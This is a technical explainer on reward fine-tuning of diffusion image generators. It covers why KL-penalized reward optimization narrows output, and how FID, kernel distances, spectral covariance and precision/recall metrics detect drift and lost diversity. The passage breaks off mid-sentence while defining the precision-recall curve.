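# Diversity and distribution metrics as signs of reward overoptimization in image generation

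## Why does raising a reward narrow what a model produces?

Reward fine-tuning further trains a pretrained image generator, the base model, so that its images earn higher scores from a reward model, a network that scores one image at a time as a stand-in for human preference. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, but the variety of images still tends to fall. One cause is the objective itself, whatever the training algorithm, as a short derivation shows.

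### The best distribution under a reward and a penalty

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the fine-tuned model produces image x, p_ref(x) the probability under the base model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the mean reward of the fine-tuned model's images. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over those same images. The divergence is zero when the two models have the same distribution and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it.

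Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, solve this in a few lines. Both terms are averages over p, so they combine into one: the objective equals −β times the average of log[p(x) / (p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]. The denominator inside the bracket adds up to some number Z over all images. Dividing it by Z gives a proper probability distribution, p*, and the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*), where p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

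Z depends only on the base model and the reward, and a KL divergence is never negative. The fine-tuned model therefore does best when it matches p*, the exponential tilt of the base model.

Tilting multiplies the odds of image x relative to image y by exp((r(x) − r(y))/β). Only the differences between rewards, relative to β, affect the result, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. As β approaches zero, the odds of any lower-scoring image relative to the highest-scoring one fall to zero. If a single image has the highest reward and the base model gives it some probability, all the probability ends up on that image, a distribution called a Dirac delta. If several images tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

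Suppose the base model makes four kinds of image for a prompt, A, B, C and D, equally often, and their rewards are 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27. The effective number of kinds, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, is 4 when all four are equally common and 1 when only one remains.

| β | Shares of A, B, C, D | Mean reward | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.2850 | 4.00 |
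| 0.05 | 33%, 27%, 22%, 18% | 0.2875 | 3.90 |
| 0.01 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.2949 | 2.58 |
| 0.002 | 99.3%, 0.7%, under 0.01%, under 0.01% | 0.2999 | 1.04 |

At β = 0.01, the mean reward has risen 3.5%, from 0.285 to about 0.295, and more than a third of the variety is gone. Raising the reward by another 0.005 removes nearly all the remaining variety.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, attribute this narrowing to expected reward being linear in the model's distribution. Each image contributes its reward times its probability, whatever else the model makes. The hundredth near-copy of an image therefore adds as much as the first, and no mixture of different kinds of image can have a higher expected reward than the highest-reward kind alone.

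### How much the penalty protects

Opinions differ on how far the KL term solves the problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score steps of reasoning, proves that for any positive β the optimum is unique and gives non-zero probability to every option that the reference model supports. It concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability can still be too small to matter in practice. In the last row of the table, D has a share of about three in ten million, so users will almost never see it.

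*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the expected-reward objective and describes the KL term as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With the same rewards as before, the four kinds would then have shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and the collapse would not occur.

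The direction of the divergence matters too. The penalty averages over the fine-tuned model's own images, so a kind of image that the model has dropped adds nothing to the sum. The opposite direction averages over the base model's images and would make the penalty for dropping a kind infinite. If the model makes only A, A is four times as common as before, and the usual divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method built on the opposite direction, therefore overstates the case when it describes collapse to a single mode under the usual penalty as unpenalized. Still, at β = 0.002 the penalty for total collapse is only 0.0028 in units of reward, against a gain of 0.015. Even at β = 0.01 it is 0.0139, which is less than the gain, although the tilt in the table does better than both total collapse and no change.

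In practice, developers cannot compute the divergence between two generators' final images. Passaro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is the squared difference between the two networks' velocity fields, the directions in which they move a noisy image at each step of generation. With suitable weights, this equals the divergence between whole generation paths, which is only an upper bound on the divergence between the final images. It can therefore penalize a change in path even when the final images stay the same.

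The same penalty strength can also affect different models differently. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 50 on two versions of the Stable Diffusion generator. With PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images, the larger SDXL produced good images at 10. The smaller version 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to try. Some researchers leave the penalty out altogether, which makes the limit β = 0 their actual objective. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, omitted it from their baseline because it slowed the gain in quality too much for a useful comparison.

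### What the training process adds

The tilt describes a finished optimization. Real runs stop earlier, and the way they get there has effects of its own.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group average. It also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27 produce the same update signals (1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34) as rewards of 30, 29, 28 and 27. Differences too small for a person to care about can therefore affect training as much as large ones.

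In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues point out that the reward model scores each image independently of the others in its group. They divide the model's output into modes, each with its own composition or lighting, and set the growth rate of each mode's share to its mean reward minus the average over all modes. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strains. A mode with a slight advantage grows and raises the average, which puts the other modes further behind until only one survives.

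In the equation's exact solution, the odds between two modes change by a factor of exp(reward gap × t) after time t. This is the exponential tilt again, with β = 1/t, which connects training time to the table above. In this idealized case, training five times as long without a penalty has the same effect as cutting β from 0.01 to 0.002, and stopping early acts as a penalty. The match is only approximate for a real network, which can't adjust its modes independently because they share the same weights.

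A second mechanism can weaken a penalty, according to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu and colleagues), which also introduces DRIFT, a training method that rewards variety. The paper splits the training gradient into a "reward pull" and a "diversity push-back", both averaged over images that the current model generates. As the model moves towards high-reward images, it generates fewer of the others, and the push-back for an image that never appears is zero. In the example at β = 0.01, D has a share of 3%, and a group of 16 images contains no D about 59% of the time. Once the share falls to 0.1%, 98 groups in 100 contain none. The paper adds that training drives the model towards images that the base model covers poorly, where the penalty gives weak guidance, and that small discrepancies accumulate over the many steps of generation.

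Sampling affects the speed and noise of training but does not change the optimum. If training could average over every image that the model might make, a rare image would still get a correction, though a small one, because the correction scales with the image's share. Liu and colleagues plot the region that the model's images occupy during a GRPO run, and the region shrinks steadily. The tilt alone would also shrink the region, so the paper's evidence does not isolate the mechanism.

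### Why the early steps matter most

Diffusion models and their relatives start from random noise and remove it over some tens of steps, some of which affect variety more than others. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a generator of celebrity faces. They fine-tuned it separately for three rewards: an aesthetic score, small JPEG files and large JPEG files. They then started each image with the fine-tuned model and switched to the base model at some point in the 40 steps. Most of the difference between the two models' final images arose in the early, noisy steps, and the base model could change little when it took over halfway. The test covered only 15 generation paths and one subject, faces.

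Two other groups reached the same conclusion using different methods. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues generated images that shared their first steps and then diverged, and measured how alike they were with DreamSim, a perceptual distance fitted to human judgements of similarity. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Jena and colleagues analysed a toy distribution of finitely many images and found that early steps determine which mode an image belongs to, while later steps add detail.

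The standard KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this narrowing because it is weakest early in sampling, when the layout of the picture takes shape. At each step, the KL term divides the change in the model's prediction by the variance of the noise that the sampler adds, and that variance is largest at the start. Under the noise schedule in *DiverseGRPO*, the weight on a given change in velocity is proportional to (1 − t)/t, where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. A change at t = 0.9 is therefore penalized 1/81 as much as the same change at t = 0.1.

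If the early steps carry most of the variety, a method that doesn't train them should preserve it. Barceló and colleagues built such a method, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), which starts training from partly noised images. They compared it with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains all the steps, and measured variety with the Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct images. For the aesthetic reward, the base model had a Vendi Score of 10.34, which DDPO lowered to 4.55 and HRF to 9.89. But HRF raised the aesthetic score only from 5.11 to 5.18, while DDPO raised it to 5.55, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which steps are trained from the effect of how much the reward rises. A variant of HRF that picks its starting steps during training gives better evidence, because it reached an aesthetic score of 5.41, about two thirds of DDPO's gain, with a Vendi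 Score of 9.59.

### Narrowing and overoptimization

Jena and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable. Their proof considers a model that can represent any distribution over images, trained without a penalty on a smooth reward that is not flat at its maximum. Moving probability from any lower-reward image to the highest-reward one raises the mean reward, so at the optimum only the highest-reward image has any probability. If several images tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them, even or uneven, gives the same mean reward. With a penalty, as its weight β approaches 0, the tied images share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the base model. The proof makes no assumption about the training algorithm or about what the reward measures.

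This also explains why one attempt to stop the generator from overfitting to the reward failed. Experiments with DRaFT, a method that passes the reward's gradient back through the generation steps, randomly switched off most of the reward network during training. Averaged over the random choices, the reward is still a fixed function with its own maximum, so the generator can overfit to that instead.

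The theorem gives no guarantee for real networks, because they cannot represent every distribution. Jena and colleagues report severe collapse even with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, but they observed this only in the models they tried.

Whether a better reward can prevent reward hacking depends on what "hacking" means. Jena and colleagues define it as the production of a very small subset of samples, so narrowing counts as hacking. They contrast their result with the view of DRaFT's developers that reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because under this objective a better reward may well stop the images from getting worse even though it will not stop the narrowing.

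The proof does not imply overoptimization, the stage at which the reward still rises while what people actually want stops improving or falls. Suppose the four scores in the example are exactly right and people do like A a little more than the rest. At β = 0.002, a viewer who looks at one image is slightly better served than before, and the effective number of kinds has dropped by three quarters. If the gaps between the scores are instead errors, the number of kinds drops by the same amount and nobody is better served. Such errors are quite possible, since Jena and colleagues note that most reward models built on large preference datasets agree with human choices in at most 65–70% of validation cases. A diversity metric gives the same reading in both situations, so a fall shows that optimization pressure is at work but not whether it moves the model toward what people want.

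Diversity does not always fall. When Barceló and colleagues trained their face generator to produce images with small file sizes, the Vendi Score rose from 10.34 to 13.04. The tilt can produce such a rise. Suppose a base model makes one kind of image 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer kind's reward is 0.01 higher. At β = 0.01, the rarer kind's share grows to 23%, and the effective number of kinds rises from 1.38 to 1.72. At β = 0.002, its share is 94%, and the effective number falls to 1.24. Diversity can therefore increase early in a run and collapse later. The rise for small files may also have a different explanation, because Barceló and colleagues warn that a higher Vendi Score may come from images outside the original model's range.

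The tilt shows how much narrowing a given mean reward requires. Because the four kinds in the example start out equally common, 2.58 is the largest effective number of kinds that any distribution with a mean reward of 0.2949 can have. A model that makes only A and B, each half the time, has almost the same mean reward but an effective number of 2.0, so it loses more variety than that reward requires. Nobody can compute the tilt exactly for a real generator, but comparing models at matched reward serves the same purpose. DRIFT reports gains in diversity at matched reward, which suggests that part of the usual loss is avoidable.

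Many users want a set of images to choose from, whereas the argument so far assumes they care about single images. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu et al.) calls novelty and variety fundamental to digital art, advertising and game design, and *DRIFT* describes applications that demand diverse candidates. On this view, losing variety is itself a harm, which the reward doesn't measure, and narrowing becomes overoptimization once that harm outweighs the improvement in each image.

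The four scores in the example may also be so close because users' tastes differ, with about a quarter wanting each kind of image. If each user asks for four images and is satisfied when at least one is of the kind they want, the base model satisfies 68% of users. That share falls to 52% at β = 0.01 and 26% at β = 0.002, even as the mean reward rises. This can happen even if the reward is a perfectly accurate average of users' preferences, because an average doesn't show how much users disagree.

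It is less clear how much people would give up for variety. Jena and colleagues asked 36 participants to compare sets of nine images and collected more than 1,500 votes on diversity, quality and fit to the prompt. One set came from a model fine-tuned with DRaFT, and the other came from the same fine-tuned model with the base model steering the early steps. Participants favoured the second set on both diversity and quality. People evidently notice the loss of variety when they see nine images side by side, but because the same set was preferred on both measures, participants did not have to choose between them. The value of variety also differs by task, and the DRIFT paper limits its method mainly to tasks with several valid outputs. Human ratings can settle the question only if raters see sets of images, because a rater who judges one image at a time can't detect missing variety any more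 than the reward model can.

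## How far has the output moved from real images and from the base model?

Unlike a reward model, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. It measures how far the generated set is from a reference set, which can be photographs or the base model's output.

### Computing FID

The calculation usually starts with tens of thousands of generated images. Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, called features. The mean of these vectors, μ_g, describes the average image. Their covariance matrix, Σ_g, describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The reference images go through the same steps to give μ_r and Σ_r, and FID is

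‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the averages, and the trace term compares the spreads. A lower value means the two sets are closer.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. It treats each set of features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that the points must travel to move one cloud onto the other.

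In one dimension, the formula for the Fréchet distance reduces to (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)². Suppose the base model's output follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If fine-tuning gives every image a new style, which moves the whole curve to mean 1, the distance is 1. If the fine-tuned model instead makes only the average image, the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0, so the distance is again 1. It is also 1 if the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation doubles. The distance alone therefore cannot distinguish a new style from a total loss of variety or a gain in variety.

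Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides* that swapping the two sets of images leaves FID unchanged, so FID can't show whether the spread grew or shrank.

Reporting the mean and covariance terms of the formula separately would recover the missing information, giving 1 and 0 for the new style and 0 and 1 for the collapse. Lee and Kim split the distance further, by direction in feature space. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and the FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24% of it, and along that direction the generated images were shifted towards simple pictures of one subject. Another direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, accounted for only 3.8%, even though the generated images had just 56% of the photographs' variance along it. The averages agreed there. The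 label for this direction is approximate, since the named concepts reproduced it only moderately well.

### Photographs or the base model as the reference

FID is a rough measure of realism when the reference images are photographs, and it measures drift when they come from the base model. Passaro and colleagues use the base model's images because a comparison with photographs would mix the effect of fine-tuning with the mismatch the base model already had.

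Comparing a model's output with real images can give quite different results from comparing it with the base model's output. In the next example, the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the base model is already off by 1.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from photographs | Distance from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
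| Fine-tuned B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have moved equally far from the base model, but A's output distribution now matches that of the photographs, while B's has moved farther from it. C makes the same image every time, yet it is as far from the photographs as the base model is, so a developer who measured only that distance would see no change.

Drift can go unnoticed in this way only up to a limit. The square root of the Fréchet distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if a model's distance from the photographs stays at F, its distance from the base model is at most 4F. This limit is a weak safeguard, because with an FID of 14.6 against COCO, as in the Stable Diffusion example, the drift could be as large as 58.

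FID also depends on the choice of reference images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings, from 15 to 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six reference sets. More steps generally raised the score from ImageReward, a reward model fitted to human preferences. As that score rose, FID improved on two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which cover many subjects. The result on the sixth set, MJHQ-30K, fell in between.

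Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how densely the reference images are packed in feature space, which accounts for 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responds to extra steps. That figure is based on only six datasets, and density does not fully predict their order, since MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO but FID gave more favourable results on it. The study also relies on ImageReward to measure quality, and it varies the number of steps without any fine-tuning. Even so, it shows that FID can give opposite results for the same generator depending on the reference dataset.

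Lee and Kim found that about two thirds of the rise in FID against COCO lay along the direction from cluttered scenes to simple compositions. With more steps, the generated images moved further towards single subjects. COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, so cleaner compositions worsen a model's FID whether or not people like them. A reward that favours clean compositions could raise FID against COCO in the same way, even when it works as its developers intended.

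### Pooled and per-prompt distances

Most FID calculations pool the images for all prompts. In *ImageReFL*, a study of reward fine-tuning, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) do the same, with 10,000 COCO images as the reference. They note that FID is not sensitive to variation among images generated from the same prompt, and measure that separately.

The insensitivity arises because the pooled variance is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance between the averages of different prompts. Suppose the variance within a prompt is 1, the variance between prompts is 9, and fine-tuning reduces the output to one fixed image per prompt. The pooled variance drops from 10 to 9, and the pooled Fréchet distance from the base model is (√10 − √9)², or about 0.026. Computed prompt by prompt, the distance is 1, nearly 40 times as much. Dogs still look different from castles, and that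 difference accounts for most of the pooled variance, so losing the variety among dogs changes the pooled distance very little.

Passaro and colleagues therefore compute the distance for each prompt and average the results. For each of 256 prompts, they compare 64 images from the fine-tuned model with 64 from the base model. During training they have only 24 images per prompt, too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each, so they average the within-prompt covariances across all prompts. This average excludes differences between prompts and doesn't require many images for any one prompt.

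If the images for every prompt shift by the same amount, per-prompt distances cannot show whether the images have all shifted towards one common look.

### The floor in small samples

Two sets of images from the same unchanged model almost always have an FID above zero, because their sample means and covariances differ by chance and a difference in either direction increases the FID. In one dimension, two samples of n points each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 have an expected Fréchet distance of about 3/n, with 2/n from the means and 1/n from the standard deviations.

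The floor rises steeply with the number of features, because the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of them. For d independent features with variance 1, and a sample size n much larger than d, the floor is about d(d + 5)/(2n). With 1,000 images, the floor is 0.003 for one feature and 0.075 for ten, which is 25 times as high. With Inception's 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the reason a reliable FID takes far more than 2,048 images and standard evaluations use tens of thousands.

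Chen measured the FID floor by comparing real photographs with other real photographs. On CIFAR, a set of small images, the floor was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. It fell by a factor of about 12 when the sample grew by a factor of 12.5, which fits the 1/n rule. With only 512 ImageNet photographs per set, the floor was 58.6.

The effect is severe for per-prompt distances, which rest on a few dozen images. Passaro and colleagues warn that their values are far larger than ordinary FID values and are meaningful only relative to one another. Equal sample sizes make such comparisons fairer but don't fully remove the problem, because a collapsed model contributes less sampling noise. In the ten-feature example with 1,000 images, noise adds about 0.075 to the distance of a model whose output has only shifted, but 0.01 to that of a model that makes the same average image every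 time. If the two models are equally far from the base model, the collapsed one will therefore appear slightly closer.

A developer can measure the floor by comparing two batches of base-model images. When Passaro and colleagues built a training signal from the Fréchet distance, they divided it by the distance between two halves of a sample of 28,800 base-model images. The batches must come from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. If the seeds are the same and the sampler adds no further noise, the base model produces the same images twice and the distance is zero, however few images there are. Passaro and colleagues use the same 64 seeds for every model in their evaluation, so a slightly changed model can score below the floor for independent batches.

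### Other encoders

The most common replacement for FID keeps the formula but changes the feature encoder, the network that turns images into vectors. One such encoder, DINOv2, learned its features from a large and varied collection of images without category labels. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of an image most affect the Fréchet distance under different encoders. On portraits, the Inception-based distance typically depended most on areas outside the face. With DINOv2, the distance usually depended on the structure of the whole image as well as its main objects. This difference matters for reward fine-tuning, which can make faces, among other things, look more alike.

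The choice of encoder can change whether two fine-tuned models appear equally far from the base model. Passaro and colleagues evaluated two versions of DiffusionNFT, a reward fine-tuning method, one of which was also trained on several preference rewards. Their per-prompt distances from the base model were almost equal in Inception features (145 and 144) but differed by 9% in DINOv2 features (1,468 and 1,352). These figures also show that raw distances are not comparable between encoders.

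To make Fréchet distances comparable across encoders, Yang and colleagues divide the distance between generated images and ImageNet's training photographs by the distance between ImageNet's validation and training photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are. They then average the ratio over six encoders, which makes the result less dependent on any one encoder's blind spots.

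The Fréchet distance is still symmetric and biased upward in small samples when it is computed on DINOv2 features instead of Inception features, and it still doesn't distinguish a shift from a collapse. It also depends on the choice of reference photographs. When Lee and Pak repeated their test with DINOv2, the density of the reference set accounted for 83% of the variation between datasets, a larger share than with Inception.

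### Other distances

Kernel distances drop the bell-shaped clouds and work with pairs of images. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two:

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

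The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies this formula to Inception features with a cubic polynomial kernel. The usual estimate leaves out comparisons of an image with itself and has no upward bias. Two sets from the same model therefore score zero on average, and sometimes slightly below zero. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), a paper on physics-inspired generators, reports KID alongside FID because KID avoids FID's small-sample bias and Gaussian assumption. CMMD uses features from CLIP, a network that links images with text, and a Gaussian kernel, under which similarity decreases smoothly with distance.

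The spectral covariance distance compares only the spread of the two clouds and ignores the position of their averages and their orientation. Jena and colleagues introduced it because they expect fine-tuning to change the style of the images and want to penalize only a change in spread. They sort the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, and add up the squared differences between corresponding eigenvalues. A second version uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that halving a small variance counts as much as halving a large one.

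The table applies these distances to the one-dimensional base model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cubic kernel is (xy + 1)³ and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Only values in the same column are comparable.

| Output of the fine-tuned model | Fréchet distance | MMD², cubic kernel (as in KID) | MMD², Gaussian kernel (as in CMMD) | Spectral covariance distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
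| Shifted to mean 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Collapsed to the point 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 1 | 27 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Only −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

In this example, the cubic kernel gives a total collapse a much smaller value than a shift or a gain in variety. The exact ratio depends on the numbers chosen, but the weakness also appears in Chen's simulations. With 100 features and 100 samples, a test based on KID detected a reduction in spread of between 5% and 25% less than a quarter of the time. Chen explains that when a model narrows, its images are more alike than the average pair in the combined sets, while the reference images are less alike than that average. MMD adds these two deviations, and they largely cancel. KID therefore removes one fault of FID but responds poorly to a loss of variety, which is the change that matters most here.

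The last row of the table shows a model with only two kinds of output. Its mean and standard deviation match those of the base model, so its Fréchet distance is zero. The cubic kernel also misses it because the third moments match. Chen showed a similar failure with real encoders, using 512 pictures of visual noise optimized to match the Inception mean and covariance of ImageNet. They had an FID of 24.7, while held-out photographs had 58.6, nearly all of it due to the small sample size. A model that makes only a handful of different images can't reach a Fréchet distance of zero if the reference features vary in all 2,048 dimensions, because matching their covariance takes at least 2,049 different images. Of the four measures, only the Gaussian kernel detects the two-output model, because with enough samples its MMD is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical.

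The spectral covariance distance is the only column that distinguishes a shift from a collapse. But it also rises when variety increases, and it doesn't detect when one kind of variety replaces another. For example, if the base model's images vary widely in pose and little in colour, and fine-tuning exactly swaps those two amounts of variation, the distance is zero.

The logarithmic version is hard to apply when the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of zero, because zero has no logarithm and the result depends on how the software treats those directions. Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts, or 2,000 per model. Even with all of them pooled, the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has at least 49 eigenvalues of zero.

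Chen's proposed diagnostic, ZID, also computes the difference between the similarity within the reference set and the similarity within the generated set, so that the two deviations add up instead of cancelling. It keeps the sign of this difference, which shows whether the generated images are too much alike or too varied. Chen tested ZID by raising guidance, a sampling setting that makes images fit their label more closely but less varied, and it correctly identified the loss of variety at high settings. He did not test reward fine-tuning, but the same comparison works with base-model images as the reference.

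### Distance along the denoising path

Developers who train with a KL penalty already have another measure of drift, and others can log it without training on it. The fine-tuned model generates an image step by step, and at each step both models receive the same noisy picture. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner picture. If the two Gaussians have the same variance σ² and their means are m and m_base, the KL divergence for that step is

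‖m − m_base‖² / (2σ²)

The sum over all steps, averaged over many generated images, is the divergence between the two denoising paths. Jena and colleagues simplify it to an equally weighted sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between the two networks' noise predictions.

This measure needs no feature encoder or reference images. It is exactly zero for an unchanged model, and a small sample makes it noisy but does not bias it upward. It requires a sampler that adds noise at each step, because σ would otherwise be zero. Some training methods instead add fresh noise to finished images and compare the two networks on those, but Passaro and colleagues note that the result then corresponds less closely to the true divergence.

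The path measure is only an upper bound on the divergence between the final images, and even the exact divergence does not distinguish a shift from a narrowing. In the one-dimensional example, moving the mean from 0 to 1 gives a divergence of 0.5, and so does shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.40. A collapse to a single point would give an infinite value, so KL rises more sharply than the Fréchet distance in the last stages of a collapse. But its units have no visual meaning, so a given value may correspond to an obvious change or to one that nobody would notice.

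### Images from the same seed

The base and fine-tuned models can also generate images from the same prompt and seed. If the sampler adds no further randomness, any difference between the two images comes from fine-tuning. The distance between the images' feature vectors, averaged over many seeds and prompts, measures how much a typical image has changed. This doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, so a few dozen pairs can give a usable average. An unchanged model scores zero.

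The average squared distance between same-seed images is never smaller than the Fréchet distance between the two sets in the same features. In the picture of moving clouds, the Fréchet distance uses the least movement possible, while the seeds fix which point moves where. The gap between the two measures can be large. Suppose the base model turns the noise value z into the image z, and the fine-tuned model turns it into −z. Both models produce the same distribution, so the Fréchet distance is zero, but the average squared distance between paired images is 4. A user who relies on a saved seed would get a different picture, even though someone who generates many images would lose nothing.

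Same-seed pairs are also a simple way to tell a new style from lost variety. A pure shift in style moves every image by the same vector. A collapse onto the average image moves the images in different directions, and these movements average to zero. The average squared distance between pairs can be the same in both cases, but the movements vary from image to image only in a collapse.

Jena and colleagues compare images generated from the same six seeds before and after fine-tuning for PickScore with DRaFT, using the prompt of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The base model's images differ in pose and background, and the fine-tuned model's images have lost this variation. Their distribution metrics and those of Passaro and colleagues also use matching seeds, but they compare the images as two sets rather than measuring the distance between images with the same seed.

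### FID and human judgement

In 2023, Stein and colleagues published the largest comparison of FID with human judgment. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether images from 41 generators were real or generated. The study ranked the generators by how often people mistook their images for real ones. Diffusion models were the most convincing on three of four datasets, but generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, often had a better FID. Replacing the Inception encoder with DINOv2 resolved this mismatch, which differences in variety did not explain. With the same encoder, the Fréchet and kernel distances produced essentially the same rankings, so the mismatch came mainly from the features.

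This evidence is useful as history but applies only partly to reward fine-tuning. The study's generators were each trained on a single dataset and did not use text prompts. Participants also judged realism, whereas developers fine-tune for preference, and people may well prefer an image that looks less like a photograph.

Later work has strengthened the case against FID as a measure of quality, mostly without new large panels of raters. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study on combining diffusion models, summarizes earlier findings that FID depends on how closely the mix of ImageNet categories in the generated images matches that in the reference images, which can mislead on portraits. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or less. FID therefore ranks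 these generators' images above real ones, although people can still easily tell them apart. Under the six-encoder ratio, where real photographs score 1, the best result in their paper is 1.89.

*AdvFD* (2026) shows more directly that FID can improve while images are visibly damaged. Adding a single learned noise pattern to generated images lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it left clearly visible artefacts. The pattern was deliberately optimized, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning would produce the same error.

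These findings matter less for drift than for realism, because a poor measure of quality can still detect that a model has changed. But an encoder may fail to detect a change that people consider important, or give a large value to one they don't notice, so Passaro and colleagues report drift in both Inception and DINOv2 features.

### Reading a rise in drift

Any increase in reward requires some drift from the base model, because the same images receive the same scores. The exponential tilt gives the smallest possible KL at a given mean reward. In the example with four kinds of image and β = 0.01, that minimum is 0.44.

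Real runs may move much further from the base model than their reward requires. Passaro and colleagues compared methods at a score of about 0.95 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The per-prompt FID from the base model ranged from 111 to 159, so some methods moved further than was necessary to reach that score. Some of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

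A model's distance from the base model is weak evidence of whether its images got worse. On DrawBench, a set of prompts outside the training task, the method AWM had a distance of 184 from the base model, and the version of DiffusionNFT with several preference rewards had 175. AWM's ImageReward score was 0.57, well below the base model's 0.86. DiffusionNFT's was 1.46, though that score is open to doubt because DiffusionNFT had trained on closely related rewards. Both models had also lost about half or more of the base model's variety, which could not be inferred from their distances or ImageReward scores. DreamSim's measure of how different the images for one prompt are was 0.27 before fine-tuning, 0.13 for AWM and 0.11 for DiffusionNFT.

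## Is the model producing fewer kinds of image?

A large distance from the base model can come from a new style, a loss of variety or both, so researchers measure variety separately. Some metrics measure how much of a reference set the fine-tuned model can still produce. Others use no reference set and measure only how much the model's images differ from one another.

### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) replaced FID's single distance with two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's output that could have come from the reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model can produce. FID cannot separate the two. For example, two generators of handwritten digits had FIDs of 32 and 29, although one made realistic images of only some digits and the other made poor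 images of all of them.

Suppose the base model makes four kinds of image, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the fine-tuned model makes only A. Everything the fine-tuned model makes is something the base model also makes, so precision is 1. Three quarters of the base model's images have no counterpart among the fine-tuned model's, so recall is 1/4. If the fine-tuned model instead made all four kinds and the base model only A, the two values would swap, but FID would stay the same.

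The answer is less obvious when the model still makes every kind but in uneven amounts. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore define a curve instead of a single pair of numbers. If P(x) is the share of kind x in the reference set and Q(x) its share in the generated set, each positive number λ gives one point on the curve:

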